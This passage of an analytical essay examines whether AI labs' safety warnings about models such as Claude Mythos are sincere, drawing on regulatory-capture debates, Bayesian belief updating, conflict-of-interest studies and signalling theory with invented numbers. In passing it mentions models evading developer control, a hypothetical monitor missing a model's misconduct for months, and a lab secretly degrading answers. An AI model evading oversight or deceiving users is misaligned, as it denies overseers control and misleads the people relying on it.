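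People who want strict regulation worry about regulatory capture as well. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf objected to Amodei's comparison between evaluators in labs and supervisors in banks, because bank supervisors are effective only when a government can impose serious penalties. The November plan partly addressed this objection by giving an agency the power to stop a training run.

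### The bill Anthropic circulated in private

The best evidence for capture came from a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices but had not meant to publish. Politico reported on it on 16 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

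Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's AI bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House proposal, and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. To Hashim, Anthropic seemed to have put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

Anthropic replied that the draft contained policies it had openly promoted since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that congressional offices had wanted those ideas written as legislative text, and that the draft left out some things the company wants to become law. Some of Amodei's September ideas were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a circulated bill isn't a wish list, but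 thought Anthropic's willingness to settle for those terms was a very bad sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company soon said it would revise the draft.

The leaked draft doesn't fit Sacks's version of capture, because a weak law is easy to obey and keeps few startups out of the market. The draft could still be capture by the labs as a group, because a high bar for government action protects any lab with a model to release. Anthropic had also recently faced an abrupt order, when the government forced it to switch off its newest models in June.

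By the end of November, Amodei was asking for much more. He wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits, and that the government should be able to block training as well as release. Critics may have changed the company's mind, or it may be easier to ask for strong rules in an essay than in a bill. The text Anthropic supports when the new Congress meets will be better evidence than either document.

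### When caution happens to be good for business

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology and business newsletter Stratechery, thinks Anthropic's leaders believe that they alone take superintelligence seriously enough, and that this belief leads them to excuse one self-serving policy after another. His accusation doesn't depend on their being dishonest. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, written after the June shutdown, he sympathized with cynics who see the company's warnings as marketing, but considered the slow release of Mythos justified.

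His examples come from the launch of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. Anthropic announced that it would keep all customer data for 30 days, even for businesses to which it had promised not to keep any. It said this would help it catch people trying to bypass the model's safeguards, and that it would not train on the data. Anthropic also decided to make Fable worse at helping people develop rival frontier models, without telling them. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it instead sent such requests to an older model and told the user.

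Thompson called it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that such policies were so good for business. His theory is hard to refute, because he can count a profitable safety policy as self-interest and a costly one as proof of sincere belief. As an example of a costly one, he mentions Anthropic's fight with the US Department of War to keep controls on the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue for its mission, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it does so sometimes but not always.

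A more useful test is whether the safety reason requires the specific policy the company chose. Secretly weakening Fable's answers fails this test. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up less careful developers, and its revised policy could serve much the same purpose without deceiving customers. The data policy does better, since a company needs some record of an attack to study it. But, as Thompson suggests, Anthropic could have stored the data with a third party to guarantee that it would not train on them.

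### Alexander's defence of the labs

In October Alexander argued that the story of a corporate plot was clearly false, because experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and the supposed plot would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first, Alexander cites the AI Impacts survey and two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. Yoshua Bengio began giving similar warnings the same year. Alexander also points to people who gave up money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, for example, he risked losing $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

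This makes it very unlikely that the labs invented the fear, but they could still be amplifying a real one because it suits them. Former employees are also not a random sample of experts, since people who already worried about AI were more likely to join a lab known for safety. Some experts aren't worried, including Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, so he has a stake too.

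Lab leaders' earlier statements are stronger evidence, at least for Amodei. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology, he debated the risks of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could learn to cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Amodei's 2026 plan for coordination closely resembles what he wanted nine years earlier, so he did not think it up to help a share offering. But someone with an old and sincere belief can still choose a profitable moment to talk about it, or gradually come to think that what is good for the company is good for the world.

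Alexander's third reason also has some merit. If the labs hoped that fear would win them friendly regulation, they had gained little by December. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described "political intransigence" in Washington. A month later, officials there regarded the AI leaders as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there was still no new law. However, this failure doesn't rule out an attempt to shape regulation, since companies often pursue bad strategies. The argument is also weaker against the advertising accusation, because a lab can win customers without winning votes in Congress.

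These replies make a good case that the labs' leaders are sincere, and they are strongest against the claim that the leaders made the danger up. They are much weaker against Thompson, who assumes sincerity, and Karpf, who was willing to grant it for the sake of argument. They also cannot establish that the warnings are correct. Bode thinks the worried researchers got "spooked by their own card tricks", which would make them honest but wrong. A lab could also be right about a danger while exaggerating its concern to impress investors.

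### Who promotes the backlash

The critics' motives deserve the same attention. Johnston, writing for the newsletter Model Republic, used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X that attacked people who warn about AI, and identified dozens of accounts pushing the message. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling the effective altruism movement a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the political left. All nine had existed for a long time, and all became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

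Many of the most active accounts belonged to people or groups with an interest in light regulation, including the White House, the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and political groups that the firm helps fund. Johnston concludes that the critics' accusation of a well-funded influence campaign applies to the critics as much as to their targets.

Johnston's evidence shows that people with industry ties promoted the backlash heavily, but not that they started or coordinated it. Independent anger would also produce a sudden rise in posts after a huge news story. Because Johnston searched for accounts that made these attacks, his sample can't show what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. He acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known ties, that a few critics on the left also dismiss the fears as industry hype, and that safety groups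 are well funded and deserve skepticism. He also has a position in this dispute, having founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against what it sees as AI companies' irresponsible behaviour.

The individual critics differ widely in what they stand to gain. Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as a presidential adviser. Ng's company sells AI training, so public distrust of AI is bad for it. Shoker and Khlaaf have no comparable stake in light regulation and want more scrutiny of AI companies. Johnston's findings therefore barely apply to the distraction argument.

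They also don't refute Sacks. Whether a safety law would burden small companies depends on which developers it covers and what it requires of them, which anyone can check by reading the bill.

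## Why does the same warning persuade some experts and put off others?

Some security specialists took Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview as a sign that AI hacking had become dangerous, while others took it as a sign that Anthropic was good at publicity. The two groups could both have reasoned well. Anyone who hears a lab's warning has to judge the claim and its source together, and two people can do that without making a mistake and still disagree more than they did before.

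Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when the same evidence can rationally move people's beliefs in opposite directions. One of their examples is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two people glance at the board and agree that white has the stronger position. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is better. They agree about the board and about what good chess looks like, but they differ over a background fact that determines what the board is evidence for.

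Jern and colleagues proved that if a piece of evidence depends only on whether a hypothesis is true, and two rational people agree on how it depends on that, the evidence shifts their beliefs in the same direction, however far apart they started. For their beliefs to move in opposite directions, another factor must also influence the evidence, and they must expect different things of that factor. For a warning about AI, the obvious candidate is the kind of lab that issues it.

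### Two readers and one warning

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two kinds of lab. An honest lab warns 90% of the time when a danger is real and 5% of the time when it isn't. A promotional lab, which cares only about its image, warns 50% of the time when the danger is real and 90% of the time when it isn't. Warning about an imaginary danger makes the promotional lab's product sound impressive at little risk, while warning about a real one may bring regulators, lawsuits and nervous customers, so the lab often keeps quiet about real dangers.

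Two readers each think there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. The trusting reader is 80% sure the lab is honest, and the skeptical reader is only 10% sure. The table shows how many warnings each would expect in 2,000 such cases, where the danger is real in half of them.

| | Trusting reader | Skeptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings when the danger is real | 720 from honest labs + 100 from promotional labs = 820 | 90 + 450 = 540 |
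| Warnings when it isn't | 40 + 180 = 220 | 5 + 810 = 815 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 79% | 40% |

Both readers put the danger at 50% before the lab issues its warning. Afterward, the trusting reader's estimate rises to 79% and the skeptical reader's falls to 40%, though neither has ignored any evidence. With these numbers, the warning makes anyone who is less than 32% sure of the lab's honesty less worried.

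The fall depends on assuming that a promotional lab warns more when there is nothing to fear. If it warned 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, the skeptical reader would expect 900 true warnings and 815 false ones, and their estimate would barely move, to about 52%. Distrust alone therefore makes a warning nearly uninformative rather than reassuring.

How a skeptic reacts to a lab's silence shows whether they treat warnings as evidence of safety or just disregard them. Someone who lowers their estimate of the danger after a warning must raise it when the lab says nothing. With the original numbers, silence would raise the skeptical reader's estimate to 71%. Critics who call the warnings marketing seldom say that a quiet lab would alarm them, so most of them should probably disregard a warning rather than treat it as evidence of safety.

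Sincere warnings can also be uninformative. If a lab's staff saw danger everywhere, they too would warn 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real. A reader who knew this would learn just as little from them, even with proof that they were sincere. Amodei's long record of worrying about AI therefore gives a skeptic little reason to think he is right.

The warning also lowers both readers' trust in the lab, because promotional labs warn more often than honest ones. Of the 1,040 warnings the trusting reader expects, 760 come from honest labs, so this reader's trust falls from 80% to 73%. The skeptical reader's falls from 10% to 7%. Trust changes much more when readers find out whether the danger was real. If it was, the trusting reader becomes 88% sure that the lab is honest, and if it wasn't, only 18% sure.

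This may explain some of the present difference in trust. Two developers who felt the same about OpenAI in early 2019 could have come to opposite conclusions about the GPT-2 warning, and then started with very different levels of trust in the next one.

Evidence from a source both readers trust moves them in the same direction. Suppose an outside test comes out positive 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. After a positive result, the trusting reader would put the chance of danger at 94% and the skeptical reader at 73%, both higher than before. Mozilla's Firefox repairs may have impressed skeptics more than Anthropic's own counts for this reason.

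### When the readers disagree from the start

Jern and colleagues use "contrary updating" for two people moving in opposite directions, and reserve "belief polarization" for people who begin on opposite sides and both become more certain. The same invented numbers can also produce polarization. If the trusting reader had started at 60% and the skeptical reader at 40%, the warning would have raised the first to 85% and lowered the second to 31%.

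Polarization can also come from different ideas of what safety looks like. In a 1991 study by Scott Plous, which Jern and colleagues discuss, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical accounts of a real breakdown that ended safely. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents more certain that it is unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may expect breakdowns and look at whether the safeguards hold, while opponents may count any breakdown as a sign of danger. A lab risks the same split when it reports catching a model misbehaving in a test, because some readers will take the report as evidence that the checks work and others as evidence that the model misbehaves.

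Jern and colleagues say that experiments like Plous's can't rule out that real people diverge for good reasons, but this doesn't prove that they do. When the researchers simulated situations in which rational divergence is possible, with probabilities chosen at random, it occurred in 5% to 12% of cases. That is too often to dismiss as a curiosity, but people whose views diverge after reading a system card may still just be seeing what they want to see.

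The standard account cannot justify a change of opinion that a person can predict. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that it requires a person's present opinion to match their best estimate of their future rational opinion. A developer who knows, before opening a lab's next report, that it will leave them more skeptical breaks this rule, because they should already be that skeptical. Dorst argues that predictable polarization can still be rational, but has to reject the standard account to do so.

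### What a conflict of interest costs a source

The experiments closest to a test of AI labs' warnings come from economics and medicine, where researchers varied what they told readers about who produced a finding. Applying their results to AI labs is an inference, and some of the results apply better than others.

*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) surveyed academic economists and a representative sample of 1,500 Americans. Respondents read nine short descriptions of research findings and rated how much they believed each one. After each rating, they learned something about the source, usually a conflict of interest, and reported how this changed their trust. On average, conflicts cut trust by 28%. For the economics findings, trust fell less among people with more expertise, by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary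 economists and 25% among leading ones.

The 28% fall in trust understates the effect of a conflict of interest because readers already suspect that some papers are conflicted. Suppose a reader gives a clean paper 100 points of trust and a conflicted one 61, and thinks that 39% of papers are conflicted. Before learning whether a particular paper is conflicted, the reader gives it the weighted average, about 85 points. Learning of a conflict lowers this to 61, a fall of 28%, although a conflicted paper is trusted 39% less than a clean one. In general, if r is the measured fall in trust and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted, the discount for a conflict is r / (1 − λ(1 − r)). Barrios and colleagues estimated λ from authors' disclosures in two economics journals and put the average discount at 39%.

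The discount is the more useful figure for a frontier lab because the lab's main conflict of interest is already well known. Readers learn nothing from being told again that Anthropic sells Claude, and they have already lowered their trust in Anthropic by as much as they think that warrants. They disagree about how large that reduction should be, as the two readers in the invented example do.

The size of the payment had little effect on trust. When a researcher who wrote a paper on a trading strategy had received a $10,000 consulting fee from a company that used such strategies, trust fell by 37%. When the fee was $1 million, it fell by 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this fits a worry that honest researchers drift towards convenient conclusions, known as motivated reasoning, better than a worry that they sell their results. If technical readers see labs in the same way, a lab's credibility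 may depend little on the exact size of its share offering. However, no stake in the survey was nearly as large as a frontier lab's.

Survey respondents lost the most trust in a study when the company that supplied its data could review the results before publication. In one description, a credit card company had supplied the data for a study of a digital payments platform. Trust fell by 52% when respondents learned that the company had kept a right of review, and rose by 12% when they learned instead that it had waived that right. Economists produced nearly all of the rise, with increases of around 20%, while the public barely reacted. In a summary of the survey, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues urged journals to refuse papers whose data providers keep review rights beyond what confidentiality requires.

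Of the cases in the survey, this one is most like a lab's. A lab controls most of the evidence about its own model and may also keep some say over outsiders' reports. The comparison suggests that technical readers may object more to a lab's control of the evidence than to its revenue, and that a lab could gain trust by visibly giving up some of that control.

The percentages themselves don't carry over, because they depend on how Barrios and colleagues turned the phrases respondents chose into numbers. They counted "somewhat" less trust as a fall of 20% and "seriously" less as a fall of 50%. A different conversion would change all the figures but not the broad comparisons between conflicts. The economists may also have been unusually sensitive to conflicts, since only 18% of the leading ones and 8% of the others responded, and they knew what the survey was about. However, on two findings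 from the natural sciences, the economists' trust fell by about as much as the public's, and people in the public sample had not known the subject when they agreed to take part.

Economists' trust fell less when the conflict of interest was in their own field. When the trading paper's author had earned $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and by 36% among specialists in industrial organization, who study markets and competition. For a paper on supermarket mergers whose author had earned $400,000 as a company's expert witness, trust fell by 39% among financial economists and by 23% among the competition specialists. Economists did not start out with less trust in their own field's findings, as they would have if they had simply expected more conflicts there. Barrios et al. conclude that people underestimate the bias of their close colleagues.

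Personal ties to frontier labs are a shaky explanation for the split. Many machine-learning researchers know people at these labs, so they might discount a lab's warning less than a security engineer or an open source maintainer would, and each group could then regard the other's reaction as biased. But in the University College London survey of AI researchers, those who worked at companies were more likely than others to name hype as their main worry.

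### Why some doctors react and others don't

Studies of doctors are less consistent. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published an experiment in the New England Journal of Medicine in which internists read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and who had paid for it. According to Science-Based Medicine, a blog that examines medical claims, the doctors were good at telling strong trials from weak ones, but they marked down any trial a drug company had paid for, however rigorous it was. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe a drug were about a third lower when the summary disclosed company funding than when it mentioned no funding. They were half as willing to prescribe drugs from company-funded trials as drugs from trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

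The journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, disliked this result and argued that doctors should judge a trial by the quality of the information in the full report. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) replied that no report contains enough information for that. A company can test its drug against a weak competitor, leave a disappointing trial unpublished or change which outcome it emphasises, and the published trial may still look rigorous.

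Barrios and colleagues' review of the medical literature supports some distrust of industry-sponsored studies, but more for some types of study than others. These studies were on average 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant findings that favoured the sponsor. The gap was small for randomised trials and very large for observational studies, in which researchers don't assign treatments. Distrust is therefore most useful where researchers have the most freedom in how they test and what they report. A lab that tests its own unreleased model has a great deal of that freedom.

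*Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* (Lacasse and Leo, 2011) reports a strong reaction to a more disreputable case. Fifty hospital clinicians read one of two descriptions of a trial in which an invented antidepressant had proved safe and effective for children. In one, the professor who presented the trial took no industry money. In the other, the drug's maker paid the professor about $100,000 a year, and an uncredited writer had written the paper. Clinicians who read the second version rated the work 11 points lower on a 35-point credibility scale.

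The clinicians used the scale to rate whether the information was accurate and whether the professor presenting it was honest, and Lacasse and Leo found that they did not separate the two. Nothing in the description suggested that the data were wrong, but clinicians who doubted the professor doubted the data too. In the argument over AI, people who confuse a lab's sincerity with its accuracy may be making the same mistake.

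Two larger experiments found little or no reaction. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, had 395 Dutch psychiatrists assess a summary of an invented antipsychotic trial. Those who saw a notice that a drug company had funded the trial rated the summary's credibility at 4.64 out of 10, and those who saw no notice rated it at 4.76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the psychiatrists agreed strongly, at 8.0 out of 10, that a drug company can influence a study's results.

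In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) showed 354 French general practitioners one summary each from a set of 75 real company-funded trials, with the names removed. Confidence was 0.4 points out of 10 lower when the summary disclosed the funding and the authors' conflicts of interest, a difference that could easily have been chance. But they had designed the trial to detect only a large effect. Their results are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 0.4, so they could have missed a moderate loss of confidence.

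Much of the disagreement comes from how readers learned of the conflict of interest. Barrios and colleagues asked people outright how a disclosure had changed their trust, which encourages them to say that it had. Kesselheim's internists each saw all three kinds of funding notice, so they could easily notice the contrast. According to NEJM, they also knew that the study was about funding, although their invitation mentioned only prescribing decisions. The Dutch and French doctors each read one summary, with the funding notice at the end, and did not know what the researchers were testing. Lacasse and Leo's clinicians didn't know either, but they learned of the conflict before they read the findings, and it was far more serious than a research grant.

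Readers' expectations probably explain some of the rest. In the earlier example, readers who already assume that a company paid for a drug trial start at 61 points, and a funding notice doesn't change their rating. The Dutch psychiatrists fit this description. They gave the trial less than half marks with or without the notice, and they found it less credible when the new drug beat the old one (4.29) than when it didn't (5.10), as though they had learned to expect flattering results. However, Tijdink and colleagues deliberately gave the trial a small sample and other weaknesses, which could also explain the low marks.

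Sah's *The paradox of disclosure* describes how disclosing a conflict of interest sometimes raises trust because people take the disclosure as a sign of expertise. Frontier labs are especially likely to benefit, since the people with the largest stake in an unreleased model are also the ones who have used it. A trusting reader and a skeptical one can therefore both cite the fact that the warning comes from the company that built the model.

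### Speaking against one's own interest

If people discount a statement because it suits the speaker, they should give extra weight to one that doesn't. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly describes a 1966 study in which Elaine Walster and colleagues found that a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement, and so had little to gain from being believed, was very persuasive.

In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken explained this effect by what listeners expect. People who know what pressures a speaker is under can predict what the speaker will say. If the prediction is right, they can attribute the statement to those pressures. If the speaker says the opposite, they tend to conclude that the facts were too strong to deny, and they change their minds more. Eagly and colleagues also distinguished between two kinds of bias. A speaker may have a one-sided picture of the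 facts, as people suspect when they think lab employees spend too much time with others who share their fears. Or a speaker may know the facts and be unwilling to report them, as people suspect when they think Anthropic is trying to raise the value of its shares.

Experts also respond to whether a source speaks against its own interest, though not always strongly. In Barrios and colleagues' survey, trust in a study of a ride-sharing company fell by 27% when respondents learned that it relied on private data and its results favoured the industry, but by 13% when the results were unfavourable. The survey also described an economist who had written a book in favour of higher taxes. Other economists trusted that economist's new paper 4% more when it contradicted the book and 5% less when it agreed, while the public trusted it 19% less either way. Speaking against one's interest mostly limits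 the loss of trust, at least when the source is a researcher whose work has already passed peer review.

Whether a lab's warning seems to go against its own interest depends on what the audience thinks the lab wants. Few companies tell customers, regulators and potential litigants that their product is dangerous, so readers who think Anthropic wants to sell a dependable assistant will see its warnings as admissions, while those who think it wants to seem powerful or to burden its rivals, as critics of Amodei's essays alleged, will find them self-serving. The classic experiments avoided this problem because everybody could see which side a criminal would normally take. People disagree about what AI labs' interests are, so the research doesn't show that skeptics ought to be persuaded.

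The same reasoning suggests that trusting and skeptical readers would both tend to believe a lab that admits something a promotional lab would hate to admit. Suppose the lab in the invented example admits that its monitoring missed a model's misconduct for months. A promotional lab would admit this 20% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it were false, while an honest lab would behave as before. If both readers again start at 50%, the trusting one rises to 95% and the skeptical one to 92%. They can disagree about the lab and still believe the admission, because neither can think of a good reason for the lab to make it up.

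By this standard, the Mythos announcement was mixed. Anthropic made the flattering claim that the model could outdo nearly all human hackers, but also admitted that the model had produced no working remote attack on the Linux kernel. A reader who distrusted the company had more reason to believe the admission, because it was unflattering. Such admissions may also make the surrounding claims more credible by showing that the lab reports its failures.

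Another difficulty is that Anthropic has warned about AI for years, so people expect it to issue more warnings whatever the facts are. They would be more surprised if Anthropic announced that a danger had turned out to be smaller than it had feared, and an occasional announcement of that kind would make its other warnings more informative. For the same reason, a skeptic can be a more credible source on AI's abilities than a lab. When Daniel Stenberg of curl praises AI tools for finding flaws, even developers who distrust Anthropic have little reason to suspect him of promoting the company.

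## When does a costly action make a warning believable?

A lab can try to persuade people who doubt its words by its actions. Economists have worked out when a costly action shows that a warning is sincere, and a high cost alone is not enough. Yet a lab's defenders often argue that a company must mean its warnings if it delays models, pays for safety research and asks for regulation, because all of that costs money.

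### What a lab can convey just by talking

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true, but it can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine an employer with a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and an applicant, Sally, who alone knows how able she is. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would struggle in the hard one, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. But if the hard job pays better and Sally wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim to be able whether or not she is, and the employer will learn nothing from her answer.

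A lab's interests partly overlap with the public's. Its staff don't want a catastrophe either, but the company may gain if people think its model is more powerful, and so more dangerous, than it is. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed this mix of shared and conflicting interests in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They proved that the speaker can in effect reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that talk conveys more when the two sides' interests are closer.

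Suppose, with invented numbers, that danger runs from 0 to 10, that every level is equally likely before the lab speaks, and that the public knows the lab wants it to believe the danger is one point higher than it is. Exact figures are then useless, because the lab would add a point, the public would subtract it, and the lab would add two. But two rough words can work. Let "mild" mean below 3 and "serious" mean above 3, so that the public assumes the average of each range, 1.5 or 6.5. If the lab knows the danger is 2, it wants people to believe 3. Saying "mild" puts their estimate 1.5 points below that, and saying "serious" would put it 3.5 points above, so the lab truthfully says "mild".

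If the lab wanted to exaggerate by 2.5 points or more, no pair of words would work, and the public would have no reason to listen. Critics who dismiss the warnings as marketing are in effect claiming that labs want to exaggerate at least that much. Farrell and Rabin add that ignoring cheap talk can always be rational, because a speaker nobody believes has no reason to choose words carefully. They find this outcome absurd when the speaker has no motive to lie, but a lab often has one.

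### Why the price has to differ

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how job applicants can convince an employer that they are productive when the employer won't take their word for it. In its example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. Earning the extra 1 would cost a less productive worker 1.5 but costs a more productive worker only 0.75. Only the more productive workers therefore get the education, so the employer is right to treat it as a sign of productivity.

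Education convinces the employer in this example only because it costs the two kinds of worker different amounts. It doesn't make either kind more productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would separate them, because everybody would meet a lower requirement and nobody would meet a higher one.

A lab's action is a costly signal if it costs a truthful lab less than the lab gains from being believed, and costs a bluffing lab more. Suppose that being believed is worth $100m and that withholding a model forgoes $200m in sales. If the danger is real, withholding the model also saves the lab $140m in expected liability. A truthful lab therefore pays a net $60m to gain $100m, so it withholds the model. A bluffing lab has no liability to avoid and would pay the full $200m, so it releases the model. Anyone who sees a lab withhold the model can conclude that the lab believes its own warning.

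Now suppose the lab has too little computing power to serve the model widely, so it could have sold only $50m worth. By withholding the model, a bluffing lab gives up $50m in sales and gains credibility worth $100m. Both kinds of lab therefore withhold, and outsiders learn nothing from the decision. The table includes three other changes to the original figures.

| Situation | Cost to a truthful lab | Cost to a bluffer | Gain from being believed | Who withholds |
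|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $60m | $200m | $100m | Only the truthful lab |
| Too little computing power | None (it saves $90m) | $50m | $100m | Both |
| Sales of $300m at stake | $160m | $300m | $100m | Neither |
| No liability for harm | $200m | $200m | $100m | Neither |
| Being believed is worth more | $60m | $200m | $250m | Both |

With $140m of liability at stake, withholding works as a signal only when forgone sales are between $100m and $240m. With no liability, withholding doesn't work as a signal at any level of forgone sales, because it always costs both labs the same. A law that shielded labs from lawsuits would therefore make their restraint harder to interpret. The last row may describe a company about to sell shares, which could value a reputation so highly that it would forgo the sales even if it were bluffing.

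A truthful lab and a bluffing one can also gain different amounts from being believed. Being believed might be worth $250m to the truthful lab, which wants software vendors to fix their products before attackers strike, but only $100m to the bluffer, which wants publicity. An action that cost each lab $200m would then be worthwhile only for the truthful one.

Even a perfect signal of this kind shows only that a lab believes its warning. Spence's applicants know how productive they are, but a lab may be mistaken about its own model. In the example, a lab that expected $140m in liability would withhold the model whether or not its estimate was correct.

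Spence also limited his theory to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Labs issue warnings repeatedly, so a lab caught bluffing would make its later warnings less credible too. That risk discourages bluffing, but only if outsiders eventually find out whether the danger was real.

The lack of a costly signal also doesn't prove that a lab is bluffing. Kurlat and Scheuer (2020), in *Signaling to Experts*, extended Spence's model to employers who have some direct but imperfect information about applicants. Some good applicants then skip the signal and go to the employers who are best at recognising them. A lab with evidence that specialists can assess might likewise persuade them without a costly signal, while everyone else still waits for one.

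### When the lab pays

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2021) sorted costly signals by when and how the sender incurs the cost. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the scheme to AI. Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models. A sunk cost is money spent at the start, for instance on a testing facility. Installment costs come later, such as those a developer takes on by accepting continuing verification of its systems. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender may recover them, as a lab might if its research on interpretable models led to better products.

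These categories help describe what a lab has done, but they don't show whether its actions should convince anyone. CSET defines a costly signal by what the sender would lose by backing down. That suits a public promise, but a lab that has built a testing facility has spent the money whether or not it keeps its word. The definition also leaves out Spence's main condition, that a bluffer would lose more than it gained by taking the action.

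The difference matters for CSET's own example from industry. In its report, CSET praised Anthropic for holding back its first chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a comparable one, giving up revenue to avoid encouraging a rush. A company that didn't care about a race would have lost about the same sales by waiting and gained less from it. The delay is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders worried about a race, but much weaker evidence that the first Claude was dangerous.

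Signals also lose credibility over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons, in the context of governments that want to reassure their adversaries. First, a sacrifice that seems large now may be trivial compared with what powerful AI would later let the sender gain, so an aggressive government could behave well until it had a good opportunity to break its word. Second, the people in charge, or their aims, may change. Both problems also apply to companies. A lab that gives up $200 million today may face a choice worth $20 billion in two years, perhaps under different leaders.

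### Holding a model back

OpenAI gave up almost no revenue when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, because it did not yet sell access to its models. It lost some goodwill among researchers and received worldwide attention. A lab that cared only about attention might well have made the same decision, so the decision was weak evidence of real concern, even if the people who made it were sincere.

Claude Mythos Preview was a much more valuable product, and the worked example shows why the argument over Anthropic's chip supply mattered. To settle that argument, outsiders would need to know what sales Anthropic expected and how much computing power it had to spare, and they know neither.

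A lab can also benefit from a model it withholds. Anthropic could still charge Glasswing partners once they had used up their free credits, and a lab can use an unreleased model in its own research. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests asking how easily someone could send such a signal without taking the action behind it. A lab could announce that a model is too dangerous for customers while using it every day to build the next one. That may be responsible, but the lab gives up less than the announcement implies.

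A loss is evidence of a lab's beliefs only if the lab chose it. According to FutureSearch (2026), Claude Fable 5 stayed offline after the US government's order in June until 1 July, by which time Anthropic had agreed to add a new safety classifier. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales, but a company that thought Fable harmless would have lost them too. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the government had reportedly asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6, so OpenAI's apparent caution may not have been its own choice. As officials become more involved in releases, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a lab's restraint is voluntary.

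Outsiders must also be able to see the sacrifice. Spence used the word "signal" only for traits that others can observe and the sender can change. The training delay that Anthropic announced in November was probably expensive, but nobody outside the company can check when training would otherwise have begun.

### Safety budgets, requests for rules, and resignations

Spending on safety research is a weaker signal than its size suggests. Much of this research makes models more reliable at following instructions, which customers will pay for, and it helps a company recruit researchers who care about safety. A lab that didn't believe its own warnings would get both benefits too. The free usage that Anthropic offered through Glasswing has a similar weakness, because the credits probably cost the company less than their list price and got large customers used to the model. Its gifts to open source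 security groups did less for its sales, but a lab of that size could easily afford them. Safety spending would be more convincing if it paid off only when the danger was real.

A bluffer that asks for binding rules risks getting them, and the size of that risk depends on how likely the rules are to pass. Suppose that a law would cost a lab $1 billion and that the lab's support raises the chance of its passing by three percentage points. Supporting it then costs the lab an expected $30 million, well below the $100 million that being believed is worth in the earlier example, so a bluffer would support the law too. In late 2026, public support for strict rules had a low expected cost because Washington was hostile to regulation.

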